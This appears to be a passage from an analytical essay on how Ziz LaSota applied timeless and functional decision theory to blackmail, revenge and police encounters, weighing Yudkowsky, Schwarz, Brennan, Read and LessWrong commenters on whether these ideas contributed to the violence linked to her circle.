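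In the same comment, Ziz calls vengeance "basically the natural prototypical instance of using TDT". Revenge comes too late to prevent the injury, but people might not injure someone they know will take revenge. HPMOR treats revenge very differently. In one passage, even Voldemort's death would be one more death for future beings to be sad about. An unsigned reply beneath the comment quotes this passage and calls it a lie.

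Ziz also alleged in the comment that MIRI had paid a blackmailer, which remains unproven. She mocked the idea that a blackmailer would hear about a target's decision theory, admire it and go away. She wrote that the one she had in mind kept harassing his victims until they accepted that they couldn't reason with him. But a blackmailer who never backs down is following the no-surrender rule himself. If both sides follow it and neither can change the other's mind, both suffer the full harm of the fight.

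### Allies and enforcers

Two companion posts deal with groups, where a threat often has many people behind it. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an answer people choose without talking because each expects the others to choose it. Sinceriously's *Schelling Reach* describes a game in which two players each name a sum of money and win it if their answers match. Ziz said $1 trillion and matched one of the two people she was playing with. She used "Schelling reach" for how far people can carry such shared reasoning before they lose track of one another. *Two Coordination Styles*, a LessWrong post about how bystanders choose sides in a dispute, credits her with the term and praises her discussions of social order.

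Sinceriously's *Schelling Orders* describes a tribe of 20 in which any 19 members can gang up and enslave the last one. Then 18 can enslave the next, and so on, until enough of the rest realise that they must enforce some limit or be next. One such limit is a rule that whoever kills a member of the tribe shall die. Ziz gave her old file of commitments as another example. A single exception could ruin either, which may help explain why giving in even once seemed so damaging to her.

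The post also contains a good reason not to fight everyone. Under the rule against killing, anyone who resists those carrying out the sentence also becomes a target, and Ziz wrote of a coalition of almost everyone that "Nothing stands against that power." She wrote that a person with even one enemy is protected by having "allies who'd retaliate". So deterrence takes strength as well as resolve. Mojave accuses Ziz and her followers of applying their rule to every scenario "without considering the power difference between fighters". If that is accurate, they neglected a point Ziz herself had explained.

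### The blackmail case in figures

The FDT paper gives the clearest test of the no-surrender rule. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it herself. She would rather not be exposed, so she starts it only if she predicts the target will pay.

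A follower of CDT pays, because once the letter arrives the choice is between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and sends the letter. An FDT agent would refuse, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends it a letter.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who makes mistakes. If she wrongly threatens 0.09% of the people who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 she demands. They say an FDT agent should pay if the error rate is 0.011%, but this looks like a slip for 0.11%, since refusing would cost only $110 on average at 0.011%. The table extends their figures to a case they do not work out, in which the blackmailer's threats do not depend on the target's policy. Every row assumes that she threatens everyone who would pay.

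| Share of refusers she threatens | Average loss from paying | Average loss from refusing | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $1,000 | $0 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 | Refuse |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | Equal |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 | Pay |
| 100% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay |

Refusing does better than paying only if she threatens fewer than 1 in 1,000 refusers. If she threatens only half of those who would pay, the limit falls to 1 in 2,000. If the threat comes regardless of the target's policy, refusing loses $999,000 more than paying, so an FDT agent would pay. The theory supports refusing when the other side's decision to threaten depends closely enough on what the target would do, given the stakes, so it does not support a rule of never giving in.

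Many real threats are not like this. In *a dissent on honesty*, a LessWrong post, a traveller meets bandits who want his gold. They would prefer not to kill him, but if he refuses they will do so and take the gold from his corpse. The post calls this "not a decision-theoretic threat", because the bandits can profit even if he resists, so he cannot make robbing him pointless by being someone who would rather die.

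### Police and courts

Police and courts are mostly closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top. Officers usually arrest someone because of a report, a warrant or something they saw, whether or not they expect the person to come quietly. A judge does not drop a case because the defendant is defiant. Resisting rarely gets a person out of the encounter, and it can lead to injuries and new charges. Mojave suspects that the no-surrender rule was one reason the 2019 protesters screamed at the police, but admits that this is speculation.

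There are exceptions, where a person's policy makes some difference to what the authorities do. A prosecutor who offers a plea bargain cares whether the defendant is likely to accept it, and an officer may ignore a minor offence to avoid a scene. But a policy of resisting is worthwhile only if it deters the authorities enough to outweigh the harm of resisting when they go ahead anyway, and this harm is often very great against an institution that can call for reinforcements.

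The best argument for the rule is that a policy shouldn't be judged by one encounter. People who resist once may suffer badly for it, but others hear about it and leave them alone for years. In the blackmail example, if resisting the first threat costs $999,000 more than paying, and every later demand would also be for $1,000, the reputation has to prevent 999 later demands to break even. If giving in once would lead to demands of $50,000, preventing 20 is enough.

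The people who might make those demands must also hear about the first refusal, expect another one and choose their targets accordingly. The person who refused must still be alive and free. With police, the reputation may backfire, because officers who expect a fight can bring more officers. The reply also does not depend on TDT, because a reputation affects later threats by ordinary cause and effect, and a follower of CDT would consider it too.

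One version of the reply does need Yudkowsky's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten people who can each spend $1,000 to vote and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. If they know that they all follow FDT, each votes, because each expects the others to reason the same way. Likewise, if thousands of people used the same reasoning to deal with the authorities, they would all resist, and some kinds of coercion might become impractical. But Ziz recalled feeling almost alone in her values, so she had little reason to assume that thousands of strangers would decide as she did.

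### Schwarz's objection to the theory

All this assumes that FDT is right and concerns only whether Ziz applied it well. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal that rejected it, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the theory itself is wrong. He imagines someone who has done something that would ruin them if it became public, and who can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but can make mistakes, and nothing like this will ever happen again, so reputation plays no part. Schwarz thinks this person should obviously pay. FDT agents refuse because people who refuse seldom receive such threats, but Schwarz objects that this person has already received one, so "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

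Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts. He also grants that FDT agents may face less blackmail over a lifetime, but he denies that they do better in general, because that depends on their surroundings and on how one measures success. In one of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing even in misery. So FDT tells him to have children and be miserable, while a follower of CDT would stay childless and live better.

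If Schwarz is right, refusing can be a mistake even when the blackmailer predicts people almost perfectly, which is the situation that best suits Ziz's rule. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, refusing is still a mistake when the blackmailer would make the threat anyway. Ziz's use of the theory can therefore be faulty whether or not the theory is sound.

Schwarz thinks blackmailers can be deterred more simply. Someone whose pride makes them prefer bringing the blackmailer down to submitting has a good reason to refuse under CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this will look for another victim. Like Ziz, he sees that a vengeful streak can protect people. But his proud person wants revenge for its own sake, and she had argued on Sinceriously that such pride "wouldn't be strong enough motive" with a nuclear war at stake. She wanted people to refuse because they believed that refusing works. They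 would need to be right about how the blackmailer chooses victims, but Schwarz's proud person can refuse without any view on that.

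## Do Ziz's views extend rationalist thought or break from it?

Most rationalists who have written about Ziz since the killings think she misread Yudkowsky, but some think she acted on ideas that others only professed. The two sides are often addressing different questions, because an essay can make an act more likely without recommending it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 100,000 people who share Ziz's other opinions would become violent, and that reading an essay raises this to 1 in 10,000. Violence is then ten times as likely among readers, but 9,999 in 10,000 of them never hurt anyone and can truthfully say they found no call to violence in the essay.

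### Refusing threats and taking revenge

One LessWrong commenter argued that people who don't think hard about their choices already act more as functional decision theory and similar theories recommend than as causal decision theory recommends. For instance, they return favours and hold grudges even when doing so no longer benefits them. If so, a better decision theory should mostly endorse what ordinary people do, and anyone who derives a radically different way of life from it has probably made a mistake. Ziz could reply that ordinary people go along with the mass slaughter of animals, but that is an objection to their values, and a decision theory is about how to pursue whatever values one has.

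Another commenter accepted most of Ziz's decision theory but doubted that other people's behaviour depends closely on how she would decide. If it doesn't, the commenter wrote, escalating means "walking into bullets that were not meant for you".

Yudkowsky has written something that sounds close to the no-surrender rule. A LessWrong post, *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), quotes him as saying that a rational agent gains from being able to respond to offers that help both sides, but "doesn't benefit from building into itself a capacity to respond to threats". His example adds a third option, Nuke, to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If either player presses Nuke, both lose 100 points. A bully can threaten to press it unless the other player cooperates, and then defect. Nobody would bother to threaten a rock, so Yudkowsky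 concludes that an agent should respond to threats no more than a rock does.

The post's counterexample is a bully who nukes the occasional rock to keep other victims frightened. Suppose both players get 1 point if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. The bully scores 101 points less by nuking a rock than by defecting against it, and gains 2 extra points from each player who gives in. The bully therefore comes out ahead if each nuked rock frightens at least 51 other players into giving in. Anyone who meets this bully loses 100 points by holding out and gets 0 by cooperating. Yudkowsky had made an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish a particular way of deciding, so even his strongest wording leaves room for giving in.

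Ziz departs furthest from Yudkowsky's argument on revenge. Ignoring threats, as a rock does, doesn't involve hitting back, yet she called vengeance the natural example of using TDT. In Yudkowsky's game, a player who vows to nuke anyone who wrongs them is also making a threat. The vow works only on people who respond to threats, and Yudkowsky advises agents not to respond. Revenge may still deter ordinary people, who do respond to threats, but deterring them does not require TDT.

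Yudkowsky's known comments on Ziz's use of his theory are brief. A LessWrong commenter credited him with identifying a crucial mistake she made about it. In the same discussion, someone who appears to be Yudkowsky wrote that some people had seized on "a twisted version of this theory", which its inventors found very surprising. The commenter speculated that because people use their own minds as a template for other people's, someone under extreme stress who thinks constantly about blackmail may come to feel that everyone else is thinking about it too and predicting their every response. Someone who had experienced similar states doubted that this was common.

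### The comparison with Sam Bankman-Fried

Some LessWrong commenters thought Ziz and Sam Bankman-Fried both did terrible things because they acted on an idea's conclusions, whatever those were. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud the next year. He had said in interviews that one should keep taking double-or-nothing bets when the odds are good enough.

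One of them described a financier who accepts an 89% chance of losing everything for an 11% chance of multiplying his fortune by ten. The bet returns 0.11 × 10 = 1.1 times the stake on average, so someone who values every dollar equally should keep taking it. After five rounds the average return is 1.1^5, or about 1.6 times the original stake, but the chance of having anything left is 0.11^5, or about 1 in 62,000. On this view, Ziz reasoned in a similar way. If other people are constantly simulating you to find out what sort of agent you are, then every slight is a test, and it is worth responding out of all proportion.

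An opponent replied that neither expected utility theory nor TDT implied the conduct blamed on it. The opponent argued that any sober estimate would have shown that Bankman-Fried's fraud was likely to end in ruin, and that if Ziz believed AI could spread animal suffering across the universe, it made no sense for her circle to risk everything on private feuds. The opponent compared blaming the theories to blaming quantum mechanics for Deepak Chopra, an alternative medicine writer who borrows its vocabulary.

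Someone else in the discussion worried that people can defend any theory this way, as communists did by insisting that no communist state had been truly communist. The defence is stronger in Ziz's case because in 2017, five years before the first of the six violent deaths, Yudkowsky and Soares published an example in which an FDT agent should pay a blackmailer.

Even if Ziz made a mistake, the theory may still be unsafe to live by. If people sometimes misapply theories, and the results are worse than the mistakes people make when they rely on experience and imitate others, then theory-driven people are more dangerous even when their theory is correct. The opponent answered that grandiose people probably invent theories to justify what they already wanted to do. Both explanations could be true of the same person, and Ziz's writing gives some support to each. She worked out her views on blackmail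 in hypothetical cases well before the violence, but she had also been ready since 2012 to decide the fate of the world on her own judgement.

### Professing a theory and acting on it

A LessWrong commenter defended Ziz as a faithful student, writing that other rationalist organisations "might pretend to run on" timeless decision theory or its relatives, but seem in practice to run on causal decision theory. The commenter illustrated Ziz's own approach with her account of a dispute with a housemate she considered abusive. Ziz wrote that she thought she had an obligation "not to let him profit by aggression" that drove her from her home. She wondered whether this obliged her to stay, and considered wrecking his car.

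The charge against the organisations is hard to test. A test would need a decision where TDT and CDT recommend different choices and where concern for reputation could not explain the choice made. Outsiders rarely see such decisions. Ziz's main example was her unproven allegation that MIRI paid a blackmailer. Even if MIRI did pay, that would not show it was following CDT, since FDT agents sometimes pay blackmailers too.

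The comment is more convincing as a description of how people treated the theory. Most people who discussed TDT saw it as a set of puzzles and went on living as before. One LessWrong reader wished the community had "kept to fun puzzles about decision theory", and another answered that the puzzles themselves had pushed some people too far.

Ziz applied Yudkowsky's arithmetic of lives and his idea of heroic responsibility to herself, as he encouraged readers to do. But she set aside his rules against harmful means, which are in the same Sequences and which he wrote for people who had absorbed the rest. She arguably took the ideas she kept further than other rationalists did, but that does not make her a more faithful reader of his work as a whole.

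### Anarchism and Ziz's own additions

Eli Tyre, a rationalist who joined the LessWrong discussions in 2025, described Zizian ideology as a mixture of rationalist ideas, radical anarchism and ideas that Ziz and her friends added, such as the theory of the two halves of the brain. In his account, the rationalist ideas were the historical importance of AI, a warped version of TDT and the hope of much better mental techniques. The anarchist ideas were that the state and wider society are oppressive and that strategic violence can be justified. Tyre grouped veganism with the anarchist ideas, although Ziz was a vegan before she was a rationalist.

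On this account, the permission for violence comes from anarchism and, as Tyre understands it, from Ziz's belief that most people have fundamentally evil values and will not change. Yudkowsky's theory does not supply that permission, but the altered TDT adds a reason not to back down once a conflict has begun.

Other readers thought politics explained nearly everything. Slimepriestess, a blogger whom the newsletter writer Max Read calls "semi-sympathetic", described being hurt by Ziz's ideas in her LessWrong post *my journey to the dark side*. She later argued in a podcast that Ziz's circle were anarchists who read one another's blogs, with nobody in charge, and that they had simply taken veganism and anarchism seriously. One objection is that very few vegans or anarchists kill anyone. A commenter replied that anarchist and far-left groups have turned to violence before, such as the Bonnot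 Gang in France before the First World War and the Weather Underground in the United States. The objection also applies to decision theory, since very few people who study TDT kill anyone either. If ideas explain the violence, it was probably some combination of them.

Veganism alone does not imply that anyone should kill. One commenter who regards animal farming as an atrocity pointed out that persuading one person to go vegan spares at least as many animals as killing one meat-eater, and is legal. None of the people killed worked in factory farming.

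Slimepriestess recorded the podcast before police arrested anyone for Lind's murder, when less was known about how the cases were connected. She has since accepted that the events look fairly interrelated and that people were coordinating in some way. Tyre thinks Slimepriestess also softens Ziz's views. Slimepriestess has said that evil people can choose to stop being evil, but Ziz wrote that her best guess was that people's core values are "hardly mutable at all".

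Some readers defend parts of the blog but not all of it. One found it full of ideas that matched their own experience and said the attempts at manipulation were easy to spot and discard. Another, who was very critical of Ziz's followers, thought her distinction between a person's core self and the story they tell about themselves was close to the truth, but rejected her morality. A third said that the sensible passages repeated what other people had already written and that the rest was obvious nonsense. These readers mostly valued the psychology, especially in the early posts, so their praise is little evidence of whether her decision theory follows from Yudkowsky's.

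### People looking for a role

In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, argues that the Sequences implicitly promise that there is an art of thinking better and that people who learn it will solve their problems and join a small elite shaping humanity's future. Brennan says some readers then want a trustworthy authority to change how they think "until they become perfect" and give them a part in the plan to save the world, but they find ordinary people muddling through.

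This is a good description of the younger Ziz, who took career advice from Salamon and offered to submit to a panel's judgement. It also suggests why a person who had stopped deferring to MIRI and CFAR might attract others who still wanted someone to defer to. Jessica Taylor, who knew some of the people involved, told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities".

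Brennan interviewed ten people with ties to groups around the rationalist community. The groups included Ziz's circle, a Burning Man camp called Black Lotus, and Leverage Research, an organisation that developed its own theory of psychology. Some researchers at Leverage came to believe in demons. Most interviewees said beliefs were the core of what went wrong, and that isolation and manipulation made it worse.

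Other interviews show that the same beliefs can help people. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He told himself in the mornings that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He became a programmer and now gives money to AI safety and global health. Brennan found that groups tended to stay healthy when they had practical work that could clearly succeed or fail, and to go wrong when they spent many hours analysing one another's minds. Rationalist Fleet had given Ziz's circle such work, and it ended in the same year as the protest at the CFAR reunion. Brennan does not link the two events, and the timing alone does not show that they are linked.

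Brennan's evidence has clear limits. Brennan knew many of the interviewees personally, including former partners, and did not compare rationalists with other subcultures. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only more interesting to read about. Brennan also calls everything the essay says about the Zizians "inherently speculative", since they cut themselves off from old friends and have no former members. The claim that they have no former members is too strong, because Ziz's co-founder in Rationalist Fleet left her in 2022 and has written about her at length.

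Read, an outsider writing shortly after the Vermont shootout, is less flattering about the movement. He quotes LessWrong's list of people who would enjoy the site, which includes those willing to change their minds and to reach weird conclusions if the arguments seem valid. He thinks each quality is good by itself, but together they describe someone who is eager for self-improvement, "endlessly persuadable by sophistry", and unable to dismiss an idea simply because it sounds nuts. He argues that the movement therefore "effectively generates potential cult subjects".

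One reader's experience with Sinceriously fits this closely. The reader was horrified at first, but a trusted member of the community had recommended the blog and others said it was important, so the reader kept going back and began to obsess over it. However, many rationalists dismissed the blog on sight. Read's account also took him about a week to piece together, largely from what other people had posted online, and it gets Lind's first name wrong.

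Brennan and Read agree that the movement attracts people whom such groups can harm, but they differ on how much the content of Ziz's ideas mattered. Brennan thinks the belief of Ziz's circle in a particular decision theory was crucial. Read puts more weight on how readily rationalists let an argument change their lives, and if he is right, a different doctrine might have done similar damage. He reported that he could not find the no-surrender rule in Ziz's own writing, although he thought it sounded like her.

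### Did the ideas cause the violence?

Brennan writes that the violence happened because the people involved "believed an obscure version of decision theory" under which one should always escalate when threatened. As evidence, Brennan says they had argued for the theory long before anyone was hurt. Brennan adds that the data scientist accused of murdering Lind seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog, and concludes that nobody had the chance to control him.

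This goes beyond the evidence. The man has not stood trial. Even if he did kill Lind, he was not simply a solitary reader, because two months earlier he had applied for a marriage licence with Bauckholt's companion, who now faces charges over the Vermont shootout. Supporters of the two people charged over the 2022 fight with Lind say it was self-defence, in which case there may have been no decision to escalate.

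Better evidence that people around Ziz acted on decision theory is about one of her associates, who died in 2018 and is not accused of any violence. A man who hosted the associate for a few days, before the associate met Ziz, recalled that they perhaps took TDT more seriously than anyone else he knew. They were vegan partly because of it, and he thought, though his memory was hazy, that they had defended stealing in cases where TDT favoured it. Another commenter concluded from the associate's blog that TDT had strongly influenced how they lived before they met Ziz. So Ziz did not have to teach everyone around her to live by the theory, and some people may have come to her because they already did. But the first witness was remembering conversations from eight or nine years earlier, and neither account shows that TDT made anyone violent.

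The same man said Ziz once closed her eyes, did not respond and made the police carry her out of a flat, which he attributed to her reading of TDT. This is close to what Yudkowsky's rock would do, but protesters with no interest in decision theory also go limp when police remove them.

Isolation probably also mattered. Several of Brennan's interviewees said the main sign that someone had joined Ziz's circle was that they vanished from the internet for months. People usually judge whether an idea is reasonable by seeing how others react, which stops working when everyone they still talk to already agrees. Someone familiar with the circle told Brennan that its members lived in a story in which every action had great meaning, so a police stop could seem no more unusual than an argument about the dishes. In SFist's *Suspect in Vallejo murder distances himself from Zizian cult* (2025), Salamon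 also blamed contact with the group, saying that many young people "would have had OK lives except they bumped into the network around LaSota".

Tyre notes that "Zizian" can mean either someone who has read Sinceriously and broadly sympathises with it, or a member of a fairly tight group that allegedly planned and carried out crimes. Slimepriestess is a Zizian in the first sense but not, as far as Tyre knows, in the second, so her account of what the ideas mean is weak evidence about why the crimes happened. Many people have read the blog, some with approval, but the accusations of violence concern a handful who mostly knew one another, which counts against the idea that the blog alone was enough to cause violence. Ideas and isolation may also have reinforced each other, since someone who regards most people as irredeemable has little reason to keep in touch with them.

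In a letter he dictated to a journalist from jail in February 2025, the man accused of killing Lind told Yudkowsky "I am one of your students" and denied being one of Ziz's friends. According to SFist, he urged Yudkowsky to have a "crisis of faith" about whether animals are people, using the Sequences' term for a deliberate attempt to doubt a cherished belief. The letter shows how much he admired Yudkowsky, but also that he, like Ziz, thought Yudkowsky had failed to follow his own method to the end. He would not answer questions about his motives, and the letter does not connect TDT with the killing.

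Yudkowsky refused to read the letter. "Audience should not be a reward for crime," he said, adding that reading it would be a slap in the face to the many law-abiding people whose writing he has no time for. His reason resembles the argument for refusing blackmail, since people who expect violence to win them a hearing have more reason to commit it. His refusal also meant that he did not respond to what the letter said about animals.

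The trials may produce better evidence about motives, some of it from Ziz. In *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, Fenton (2026) reported in November that Ziz will represent herself in the federal gun case.
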